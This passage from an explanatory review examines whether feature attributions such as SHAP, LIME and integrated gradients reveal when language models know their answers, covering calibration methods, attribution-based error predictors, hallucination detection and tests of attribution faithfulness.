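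The attribution vector's length also depends on the number of words in the text. Evenly spread attributions give a length of 0.18 for 30 words and 0.09 for 120, regardless of what the model knows. Li and colleagues therefore compare examples with similar word counts and mention an optional correction for word count.

### Results on six datasets

The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with about 110 million parameters each, trained here to choose between fixed labels. There were three tasks, each with one dataset for training and testing and a second, out-of-domain dataset for testing only:

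- In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It trains on SNLI and faces more varied text in MNLI.
- In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same. It trains on Quora questions (QQP) and then faces pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- In commonsense reasoning, it picks the most plausible of four continuations. It trains on SWAG and then faces HellaSWAG, whose makers selected examples that are hard for language models.

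Li and colleagues compared CME with a much simpler method called temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied to calibration. A classifier computes a raw score z for each answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

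If two answers have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% at a temperature (T) of 1 and 73% at T = 2. Developers choose the temperature that best fits the right answers on held-out examples. Temperatures above 1 lower the model's confidence and those below 1 raise it, but the highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In one case, Guo and colleagues reduced an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding the best temperature takes a fraction of a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this method as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished model, with the main limitation that every input gets the same temperature.

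The comparison also included a rival training method from *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022). The method splits the training examples into an easier and a harder half, according to how clearly the model favoured the right label during training. It then blends each example with two from the other half, one similar and one dissimilar, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. A blend that is 70% one label and 30% another trains the model to give less than full confidence to either label.

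Park and Caragea pick the similar and dissimilar examples by "saliency", which usually refers to attributions for parts of the input. But they compute it from the gradients of the loss with respect to the raw scores. For the loss they use, these gradients equal the differences between the model's probabilities and the correct label, so they contain no information about individual words. This rival method therefore uses hardly any explanation.

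The table gives the ECE, averaged over five training runs, in percentage points, so 2.54 means 0.0254 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for ordinary training come from *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020). "TS" stands for temperature scaling.

| Model | Test set | Ordinary | Ordinary + TS | CME | CME + TS | Park and Caragea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
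| BERT | QQP | 2.71 | 0.97 | 1.66 | 0.70 | 2.05 |
| BERT | SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 2.01 |
| BERT | MNLI | 7.03 | 3.61 | 2.65 | 1.59 | 2.73 |
| BERT | TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 7.15 | 7.77 | 1.59 | 5.69 |
| BERT | HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.83 | 11.64 | 2.11 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| RoBERTa | QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
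| RoBERTa | MNLI | 3.62 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| RoBERTa | TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 7.86 | 9.26 | 1.71 | 3.94 |
| RoBERTa | HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.22 | 9.01 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

CME had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, with almost no change in accuracy on the test sets. For BERT on SNLI, ECE fell from 2.54 to 1.11. But temperature scaling, which adjusts one number of an ordinary model and uses no explanations, did at least as well as CME alone in eight of the 12 comparisons and was only 0.03 points worse in a ninth.

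CME helped much less on two of the out-of-domain datasets. On HellaSWAG, BERT chose the right continuation only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a method that can tell when a model does not know should be most useful there. CME reduced BERT's calibration error on that dataset from 12.62 to 11.64, a smaller change than the typical variation between training runs. Park and Caragea's method reduced it to 5.49.

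Label smoothing, which trains the model to assign 90% probability to the right label and split the rest among the others, also did better than CME on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett report an error of 5.73 for BERT and 2.14 for RoBERTa. However, label smoothing led to a much higher error on familiar data, for example 10.01 for BERT on SWAG. It makes a model less confident about everything, which helps on a dataset where the model is usually wrong.

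Combining CME with temperature scaling gave the lowest error in 11 of the 12 rows, and on HellaSWAG it reduced BERT's error to 2.11. This result may not be comparable with the 12.83 for an ordinary model. Desai and Durrett chose each temperature on the in-domain data. For BERT, the best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which changes almost nothing, while the best on HellaSWAG would have been 3.61. After CME training, BERT was already well calibrated on SWAG, so a temperature chosen there could hardly have cut the error on HellaSWAG by more than nine points. Li and colleagues probably chose a separate temperature on held-out HellaSWAG examples, which would give their method an advantage over the ordinary model.

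### A link that training creates

Even if all these improvements are genuine, they do not show that attributions reveal what an ordinary model knows. CME penalises the model whenever a wrong example has a higher score than a right one, so if right answers have higher scores after training, the penalty is the likely reason. The experiment shows that training a model to link scores with correctness can improve calibration, but not whether that link exists in models trained without the penalty.

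ECE is also the wrong measure here, because neither it nor accuracy, which Li and colleagues also report, shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A direct test would group an ordinary model's answers by confidence and check whether the attributions differ between right and wrong answers within each group.

Several studies of ordinary models come closer to such a test, though none quite qualifies. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) estimated a range of values for each attribution in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The ranges tended to be wider when the two most likely classes had similar probabilities. An unsure model may therefore have unstable attributions, whether or not they are weak. But the study compared the ranges with the model's confidence and not with whether its predictions were right,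 so the ranges may give a user no information beyond the confidence.

For images, the location of the attributions may matter more than their strength. *Lost in Context* (2024) found that misclassified images tended to have more attribution on the background and less on the object. *RoSHAP* (2026) shows one such case, a wrong prediction whose attributions were concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image. Using this as a warning, however, requires knowing where the object is, which is part of what the classifier was supposed to work out.

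Attributions can also help explain a language model's error after the fact. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed wrong answers by identifying which parts of the input led the model to produce one piece of text rather than an alternative. On tests of instruction following, assistant tasks and programming, the attributions made the failure visible in most cases. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis of the model's internal steps. The analysis started from answers already known to be wrong, so it does not show whether the same patterns also appear in right answers, which would prevent them from serving as a warning.

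Some errors reverse the pattern CME assumes. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites evidence that classifiers that rely on keywords can be overconfident about unfamiliar text containing those keywords. One familiar word would then have a strong attribution while the model was confidently wrong. CME might reduce the problem for keywords that cause errors during training, but it cannot penalise a misleading keyword that always predicts the right label in the training data.

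### How calibration changes the explanation

Calibrating a model also changes its explanations. For review A, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75. If the base value stays at 0.50, the SHAP contributions must add up to 0.25 instead of 0.40. The model processes the review in the same way and gives the same answer, but the attributions are weaker. The strength of an attribution therefore depends partly on how the model's raw scores are converted into probabilities, which has nothing to do with what the model knows.

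Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They calibrated trained models in two ways, including temperature scaling, and compared the maps of important pixels before and after on 2,500 images from each dataset. The maps changed significantly for all four explanation methods in the main experiments. The changes were largest for the two methods that cover or blur parts of the image and use only the resulting changes in output probability. The researchers had rescaled every map to the same range, so the pattern of the attributions changed as well as their overall strength. The spread of the contributions can therefore change even when the model's answers do not, which makes it harder to use that spread to judge what the model knows.

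Calibration often improved the maps. To test whether a map was faithful, the researchers gradually blurred the pixels it marked as most important and measured how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell. One of the two methods, Meaningful Perturbation, improved considerably after calibration. Its maps also became smoother and changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image. For the methods that use gradients, calibration made little difference to faithfulness.

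Scafarto and colleagues recommend calibrating a model before explaining it, and argue that a good explanation should reflect the model's uncertainty. They concede that there is no agreed way to validate explanations, and that their blurring test seems to favour methods that mark whole regions over those that pick out fine detail. Their recommendation makes sense for someone who wants a readable map, but it has a drawback for detecting whether a model knows its answer. The more closely an explanation follows the model's confidence, the more likely it is to repeat information already available from the confidence itself.

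### Checking whether an answer survives without its evidence

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that uses attributions to estimate a model's confidence without retraining it. The method uses the attributions to decide which parts of an input to remove, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

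1. Compute an attribution for each feature of the input, such as each pixel of an image.
2. Divide each attribution by the feature's value, which gives an estimate of how sensitive the output is to that feature.
3. Make many altered copies of the input by resetting features to a neutral value, such as black. The more sensitive the output is to a feature, the more likely the method is to reset it.
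4. Run the model on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that get the original answer.

If 930 of 1,000 copies get the original answer, the confidence is 0.93. Attributions make the search practical, because an image has too many pixels to try every combination and resetting unimportant ones would rarely change the answer.

Jha and colleagues start from the observation that wrong decisions on unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs often depend on a small set of features with high attributions. In one example, they added a printed patch to a photograph of a sailing boat, which made the model answer "banana". When they masked the 0.2% of the image with the highest attributions, the answer often changed back to the boat. The model still classified the unaltered photograph correctly after they masked the top 4%. Concentrated attributions were a warning sign in the manipulated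 picture, whereas CME trains a model to have them when it is right.

The two views are partly compatible. CME's experiments used ordinary text, where a single informative word may well be good evidence, while Jha and colleagues looked for inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. But if concentrated attributions can accompany both right and wrong answers, they are not a reliable sign of knowledge without a further check, such as Jha and colleagues' test of removing the evidence to see whether the answer changes.

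The method was tested on a classifier trained on handwritten digits. About 70% of ordinary digit images had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of images from notMNIST, another dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. Rotating the digits lowered both confidence and accuracy. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning of unfamiliar inputs, even though no one had trained the model to link attributions with correctness. But the warning was far from complete, since about a fifth of the clothing images still got a high confidence. The experiments concentrated on unfamiliar and manipulated images, so they provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes on familiar ones.

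In a safety report for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe further limits. The method requires accurate attributions, because inaccurate ones would lead it to alter the wrong features. It could also miss an unfamiliar input if small changes to that input don't affect the answer, or if the model gives the same answer to the neutral input. They conclude that a safety system would probably need a separate check for unfamiliar conditions.

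A stable answer can also be false. If the method were adapted to the question about Australia's capital, removing the word "Australia" would probably change both the informed and the misinformed model's answers, and removing "the" would change neither. The two models would get similar confidence scores, although only the informed one would correctly answer Canberra.

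## Training a second model to spot errors from attributions

Neither strong nor weak attributions reliably show that a model knows its answer, but some other pattern in them might. One way to look for such a pattern is to train a second model on answers marked right or wrong, together with their attributions.

### An early version for questions about images

In *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering*, Rajani and Mooney (2018) combined three systems that answer questions about photographs. A second model predicted whether each proposed answer was right, using the systems' confidence and features of the question and the image. Rajani and Mooney then added heat maps of the image regions that had most influenced each system. They ranked the pixels in each map by importance and measured how closely the rankings of each pair of systems agreed. They reasoned that an answer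 the systems agree on deserves more trust when the systems also agree on where the evidence is.

Adding the map features raised accuracy on the test questions modestly, from 65.54% to 67.26%. On a smaller test set, leaving out the maps hurt performance less than leaving out any other group of added features. The maps were noisy, and systems that gave the same answer often relied on quite different regions. The second model also learned from more than 120,000 labelled questions, which few users of a model could supply.

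### How Ye and Durrett's error predictor works

Ye and Durrett's method, published in May 2022, needs only one system and 500 labelled answers. They designed it for someone who uses a model over the internet and can see its answers and probabilities but cannot change it. That person may want to apply the model to a new kind of text on which it makes many mistakes. In their main experiments, the model was a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in accompanying Wikipedia passages.

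1. Run the model on 500 questions of the new kind and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Use LIME or SHAP to compute an attribution for every word of the input.
3. Label each word with its part of speech and its segment, which is the question, the passage or the answer.
4. Add up the attributions of all words with the same label, such as "proper noun in the question".
5. Train a random forest on these totals and some other features to predict whether the answer is right. Its score replaces the model's own confidence.

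In symbols, φᵢ is the attribution of word i, V(xᵢ) is the set of labels on that word, and the total for a label v is

F(v) = Σᵢ 1[v ∈ V(xᵢ)] × φᵢ

where the term in square brackets is 1 if the word has the label and 0 if not. There are 78 labels, namely the three segments and 75 combinations of a segment with one of 25 parts of speech. The choice of labels builds in a human idea of what should matter. For example, Ye and Durrett expected a model that ignores the proper nouns in a question to make more mistakes.

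An invented example shows how attributions can expose an error. The passage is "Ana Reis ran the Lisbon office. Paul Weber ran the Vienna office", and the question is "Who ran the Lisbon office?" The table gives attributions for two cases, one where the model matches "ran" and "office" and wrongly answers "Paul Weber", and one where it relies on "Lisbon" and correctly answers "Ana Reis".

| Word in the question | Part of speech | Attribution for "Paul Weber" | Attribution for "Ana Reis" |
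|---|---|---|---|
| Who | wh-word | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| ran | verb | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| the | determiner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lisbon | proper noun | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| office | noun | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Whole question | | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Suppose the words outside the question also contribute the same total in both cases. The model is then equally confident in both answers, so its confidence can't show which one is wrong. But the total for proper nouns in the question is 0.01 for the wrong answer, "Paul Weber", and 0.25 for the right one, "Ana Reis". If most of the training answers with a proper-noun total below 0.10 were wrong, the random forest is likely to predict an error only for "Paul Weber".

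### What the attributions add

Besides attributions, the random forest receives the probabilities of the five most likely answers, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the number of words with each label. These features can reveal errors too, because a model may do badly on long passages or on questions with many names. The forest is also trained on 500 marked answers, while the model's raw confidence makes no use of them. Outperforming raw confidence therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped.

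The decisive comparison is with the same forest, trained on the same answers but without the 78 attribution totals. In the invented example, the word counts for the question and passage, the confidence and the lengths are all identical, so the two answers differ only in their attributions.

Ye and Durrett measured success on the question-answering datasets by the area under the coverage curve. Instead of accuracy, their curve uses the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. They also tested a second RoBERTa model, trained on natural language inference, on two tasks with two possible answers. In QNLI the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases. For these they report the standard AUC for classifiers. All scores are out of 100 and averaged over 20 random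 splits of the data.

| Test set | Confidence alone | Forest without attributions | Forest with LIME | Forest with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

On QNLI, the forest with LIME scored twice as high as confidence alone, but nearly all of the improvement remained without attributions. The original model was right only 50.5% of the time on this task, which is no better than guessing. With two possible answers, predicting whether the model is wrong amounts to solving the task afresh, and word counts plus 500 labelled examples gave the forest much of what it needed to do that. LIME added 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across the splits, and SHAP added nothing.

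On the question-answering datasets, the areas are easier to judge against the best possible result. If a share a of the answers is right, a random order gives an area of a. With a perfect order, accuracy stays at 1 until coverage reaches a and then falls, so the area is

a × (1 − ln a)

Attributions made a large difference on adversarial SQuAD and a small one on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The model's average F1 on adversarial SQuAD was 68.0. If each answer counts as either right or wrong, ranking the answers randomly would score 68 and ranking them perfectly would score about 94. The forest without attributions closes roughly 36% of that gap, and adding LIME attributions raises this to 61%. The share rises only from 52% to 56% on TriviaQA and from 38% to 44% on HotpotQA.

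### Why a planted sentence makes errors easy to spot

Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. The sentence resembles the question but contains a wrong answer, like the one about Paul Weber. Ye and Durrett point out that the added sentence usually has the wrong names, so a model that gives weight to the names in the question is more likely to be right. Many of the errors therefore have the same cause, which shows up in the attributions.

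The features the forest relied on fit this account. On adversarial SQuAD, the most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, ahead of the model's confidence. Confidence came first on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where mistakes probably have more varied causes. Many HotpotQA questions, for instance, require several steps of reasoning, and a model can give full weight to every name in the question and still combine the facts wrongly.

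Attributions also had a larger practical benefit on adversarial questions than on TriviaQA. When the model answered only the quarter of adversarial questions that the forest rated highest, its average F1 was 82.9 without attributions and 92.3 with LIME, which matches its performance on ordinary SQuAD questions. With the same selection on TriviaQA, adding LIME raised F1 only from 84.2 to 85.4.

### Using the predictor on other kinds of text

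Ye and Durrett trained the forest on one dataset and tested it on another to see whether it had learned general signs that a model doesn't know the answer, which should also work on kinds of text for which the forest had no labelled answers. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, the forest with LIME had an area of 77.0, compared with 75.7 for confidence alone. In the other direction, the areas were 77.9 and 76.7. Some of what the forest learned therefore carried over, though the gains were little more than one point.

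Forests transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD did worse than the model's confidence alone. The forest trained on adversarial SQuAD scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, both clearly below confidence alone. Forests trained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA scored 69.3 and 68.8 on adversarial SQuAD, where confidence alone scored 70.9.

The results look more favourable in a further experiment, where Ye and Durrett mixed ordinary SQuAD questions into both the training and the test data, much as a deployed model might receive both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A forest trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA reached an area of 90.9 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD, compared with 85.3 without attributions and 85.0 for confidence alone. Part of this gain may come from recognising which passages contain a planted sentence, because the model is right much more often on the ordinary ones.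 That would raise the area even if the forest could not tell which adversarial questions the model got wrong.

Ye and Durrett's results show that attributions can contain information about errors that confidence and word counts do not. Using this information requires labelled errors and a sensible idea of which words should matter. The results do not establish a general sign that a model does not know its answer, because the useful pattern changed with the kind of mistake.

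### Fine-tuning and the cost of explanations

Anyone who can change the model can use 500 labelled examples more simply, by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on them. Fine-tuning the SQuAD model on adversarial questions raised its average F1 from 68.0 to 84.3. An error predictor cannot improve the model's answers, because it only selects which ones to withhold.

The fine-tuned model's own confidence was also usually a better guide than the forest. Its area was 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 83.9 and 78.2 for the forest with LIME. On QNLI and MRPC, fine-tuning gave about 81% and 79% accuracy, compared with 75% and 74% for the forest. The exception was TriviaQA, where the forest scored 78.7 and the fine-tuned model 77.6. But fine-tuning needed a model that already had relevant training. A RoBERTa model without the earlier SQuAD training reached an F1 of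 only 42.0 on adversarial questions after the same 500 examples.

The predictor is therefore most useful to people who cannot fine-tune, but they may find it expensive. To explain one answer about a passage, Ye and Durrett ran the model on 2,048 altered copies of the input, and on about 512 for the shorter inputs of the other two tasks. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that this limits the method and suggest it for users who pay for access to a model rather than for each query. Labelling is less of an obstacle, since with only 100 marked answers the forest with LIME still did better than confidence alone on all three question-answering datasets, though by less than a point on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

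### A repeat with retrained models

In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) reran the SHAP version on six datasets with a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD. The largest gain was again on adversarial SQuAD, where the area rose from 68.5 with confidence alone to 84.3. Gains on the other five datasets ranged from 1.5 points on HotpotQA to 13.5 on TriviaQA. But they did not test a forest with word counts and no attributions, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the explanations.

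They mainly wanted to improve the underlying model. They retrained it with additional questions and answers written by larger language models, which made its confidence more informative on most datasets. On HotpotQA, confidence alone then gave areas under the curve between 79.1 and 81.6 for the four retrained versions, compared with 74.0 before. Adding the SHAP features changed these figures by at most 0.6 points and lowered two of them. On adversarial SQuAD, the features still added more than ten points for every version. Explanations seem to help less when the model's confidence is more informative, except where a planted sentence causes the errors.

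Sachdeva and colleagues also tried attributions based on attention or gradients, which do not need the thousands of model runs that SHAP does. With the original model, these came within two points of SHAP on five datasets and sometimes did better. On adversarial SQuAD, the one case where explanations had clearly helped, they reached only about 78, compared with SHAP's 84.3.

The retrained models that were easier to calibrate also concentrated their attributions on fewer words. This finding resembles the assumption behind CME, but because it compares different models, it does not show that a given model's attributions are more concentrated when it is right than when it is wrong.

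### Large language models answering from memory

RoBERTa picks its answer out of a passage, but people often ask large language models questions without providing one. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested error prediction in this setting. They used six models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters to answer trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and places of birth. They expected attributions to be concentrated on a few words when a model answers correctly and spread widely when it does not. In one example, a model correctly named the island where a resort is located, and the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island".

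They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while the input changes step by step from a blank to the actual text. They then trained a small neural network to predict errors from the attributions, and similar networks to predict errors from the model's output probabilities and from its internal activations. The table gives the range of AUROC over the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

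| Information used to predict errors | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Input attributions | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Internal activations | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The attributions did better than guessing in only nine of the 24 combinations. Scores as low as 0.34 are odd when the training and test questions come from the same dataset, and suggest that the network had picked up accidental patterns. Training one network on the attributions, probabilities, activations and attention scores together did no better than using them separately, though Snyder and colleagues note that the combined network may have been harder to train.

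The expected difference in spread was not consistent either. Attributions were slightly more spread out for wrong answers on the trivia questions, but on the questions about a single topic they were on average more concentrated for wrong answers. Treating widely spread attributions as a warning would have been misleading on those questions.

This was a partial test of Ye and Durrett's approach. The network received only a list of numbers, with nothing to show which words were names, and the numbers had no signs to separate evidence for the output from evidence against it. The attributions were also for the first piece of text the model produced, which was a line break in 96% of cases, so they mostly explain why the model started a new line and not why it named a particular city. Snyder and colleagues tried using the other pieces of text in preliminary experiments, but this brought no meaningful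 improvement.

A rule about which words should matter is also of little use for questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Questions on the same topic have nearly the same form, and a model has to use the country's name to produce even a plausible wrong answer.

*DioR* (2025), a method for deciding when a language model needs to look something up, reports more encouraging results. The entropy of integrated-gradient attributions, which measures how widely they are spread, was distributed differently for right and wrong answers. The disagreement with Snyder and colleagues may come from the choice of models and questions, since the difference changed direction between datasets even in their tests. Two distributions can also differ visibly but overlap so much that a threshold catches few errors.

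### When the answer should come from the input

Attributions are more useful when the input contains the information the output needs. In translation, for example, an output that hardly depends on the original sentence is suspect whatever the model knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) trained a classifier on how attributions were spread over the original sentence and the translation so far. It reports a strong relationship between the classifier's predictions and hallucinations, but the labels were crude because every word of a hallucinated sentence counted as hallucinated.

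*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also groups attributions by part of speech, but for large language models that answer from retrieved documents. It measures the probability of each piece of text before and after each component of the model acts, and credits the component with the change. It then divides the credit for attention among the parts of the text that attention draws on. This splits the probability into seven sources, including the question, the retrieved documents and the layers thought to store learned facts. The seven contributions add up to the model's probability, so, as with SHAP, the features already contain its confidence.

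Averaging each source separately for each of 18 parts of speech gives 126 features, which a set of decision-tree classifiers uses to predict whether the answer contradicts or goes beyond the documents. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of such answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.91 for a Mistral model. Averaging by part of speech instead of over all words raised F1, here a measure of how well the classifier catches hallucinations without false alarms, by about two to five points on the four models compared.

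Even so, Lu and colleagues did not test the parts of speech without the attributions, the decisive comparison for Ye and Durrett's method. Each feature is zero when its part of speech is missing from the answer, so the features also show whether an answer contains numbers or names. Answers with numbers may be more likely to be wrong, regardless of how the model produced them.

Some of the learned patterns are intuitive. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, a low contribution from the documents to nouns was a sign of hallucination. Other patterns differ between models. A high contribution to numbers from the model's final rescaling step pointed to a hallucination in that model, but to a well-supported answer in the 13-billion-parameter version. A predictor trained on the smaller model could therefore misclassify answers from the larger one. The labels also record whether the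 documents support an answer, so a correct fact that the model adds from memory can be labeled a hallucination.

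## When attributions misdescribe the model

An error predictor like Ye and Durrett's can learn from any numbers that correlate with a model's errors, even attributions that misdescribe the model. But if the attributions are wrong, there is little reason to expect the correlation to hold on new inputs, and a person who reads them will be misled. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls explanations "simplified and potentially imprecise approximations" of a model's workings. The first step of the argument requires attributions to be faithful, so it fails if they are too imprecise.

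### Two tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe how much a word mattered to a neural network, so they change the input and measure how the output changes. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when the input contains only the words with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when those words are removed. A faithful attribution should score high on both.

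Suppose a model rates a review as positive, and an attribution method picks out its top words:

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Top words only | 0.80 |
| Review without the top words | 0.70 |
| Blank input | 0.50 |

The blank input shows how confident the model is with no evidence at all, so only the 0.40 above it is the text's doing. Keeping the top words preserves 0.30 of that 0.40, a sufficiency of 0.75. Removing them costs 0.20, a comprehensiveness of 0.50. In symbols, with p for the probability of the answer the model gave to the full text,

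sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀), where S = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(top words))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest)) / (1 − S₀)

and S₀ is the value of S for the blank input.

### Higher scores on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, applied both tests to BERT models that classify reviews, using three datasets of film and business reviews (SST, IMDB and Yelp) and three of Amazon reviews of music, groceries and instruments. They trained a model on each dataset, then tested it on held-out reviews from the same dataset and on two of the others. They ranked the words with five attribution methods and averaged the scores over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

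They expected faithfulness to fall on unfamiliar text, as accuracy does. Instead, comprehensiveness was higher out-of-domain than in-domain in 41 of the 60 comparisons, and sufficiency was higher in 21. They call these increases misleading, and the model trained on Yelp shows why. The table gives that model's comprehensiveness when words are chosen with DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input, and when words are picked at random.

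| Test set | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's score rises on both unfamiliar datasets, but the score for random words rises by the same amount, because removing any words disturbs the model more on these datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method out-of-domain only if it beats a random choice of words, and judging it by how much it does so.

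Part of the rise may come from the formula, which divides the drop in confidence by the gap between the model's confidence on the original input and on a blank one. If those confidences are 0.90 and 0.50, a drop of 0.05 scores 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. If the model's confidence on an unfamiliar review is only 0.70, the same drop scores 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Lower confidence can therefore make every attribution method look more faithful, including a random one.

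Several methods do badly against the random baseline. For a model trained on instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, while plain attention had 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25. Attention scaled by gradients, the kind of attribution CME uses, was the exception, beating the random baseline on every dataset. Its margin in comprehensiveness grew out of domain about as often as it shrank. These results give some support to Li and colleagues' choice of attribution for CME.

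However, methods that scored high on these tests did not reliably select useful words. Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained classifiers that saw only the words each method selected, expecting the most faithful methods to produce the best classifiers. The correlation between faithfulness scores and classifier performance was statistically significant in only four cases, though with five methods to compare, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. Scaled attention had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the Yelp model on SST, yet the classifier trained on its selections scored an F1 of 59.3 there, the lowest of the five.

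A follow-up, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), reported the opposite pattern, with higher faithfulness in-domain than out-of-domain on every dataset except Yelp. Its method, REGEX, trains models to resist small changes to their input and to align their attention with their attributions. REGEX raised DeepLift's sufficiency on SST from 0.42 to 0.71.

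The two findings concern different models, so they do not strictly conflict. REGEX's results also support its summary better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. When the model was trained on SST, comprehensiveness was higher on both unfamiliar datasets than on SST for all five attribution methods. With scaled attention, for example, it rose from 0.56 on SST to 0.75 on IMDB. Whether faithfulness falls on unfamiliar text seems to depend on the model, the test and the attribution method.

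That uncertainty is a problem for using attributions to detect knowledge. A well-calibrated model's confidence is already a decent guide on familiar inputs, so a second signal would be most valuable on unfamiliar ones. But on unfamiliar inputs, a high faithfulness score may only mean that the model's output changes easily when the input is altered.

### Different methods rank the same words differently

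An attribution also depends on who computes it and how. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. For one model, which sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of a typical text.

Rank agreement is the share of top words that two methods put in the same position. If one method ranks "charming, slow, film" and another "slow, charming, film", they pick the same three words but only "film" is in the same position, so their rank agreement is 1/3. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which means that on average at most about one of the 11 words held the same position in both lists. Looser measures gave higher figures. Two of the gradient methods shared 61% of their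 top words, and LIME's overall rankings correlated with those of the other methods at 0.4 to 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a case where a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

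The problem may be worse for transformers, the models that matter most today. *Order in the Court* (2021) measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.43 for an older type of network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a plain gradient and SHAP compute different quantities, so there is no reason for them to match. It adds that disagreement is informative only between methods that share the same output, baseline and rule for missing words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that most pairs of methods agree more when their lists of top words are longer. Two methods can also be useful without matching, since Ye and Durrett's predictor worked about equally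 well with LIME and SHAP on adversarial questions.

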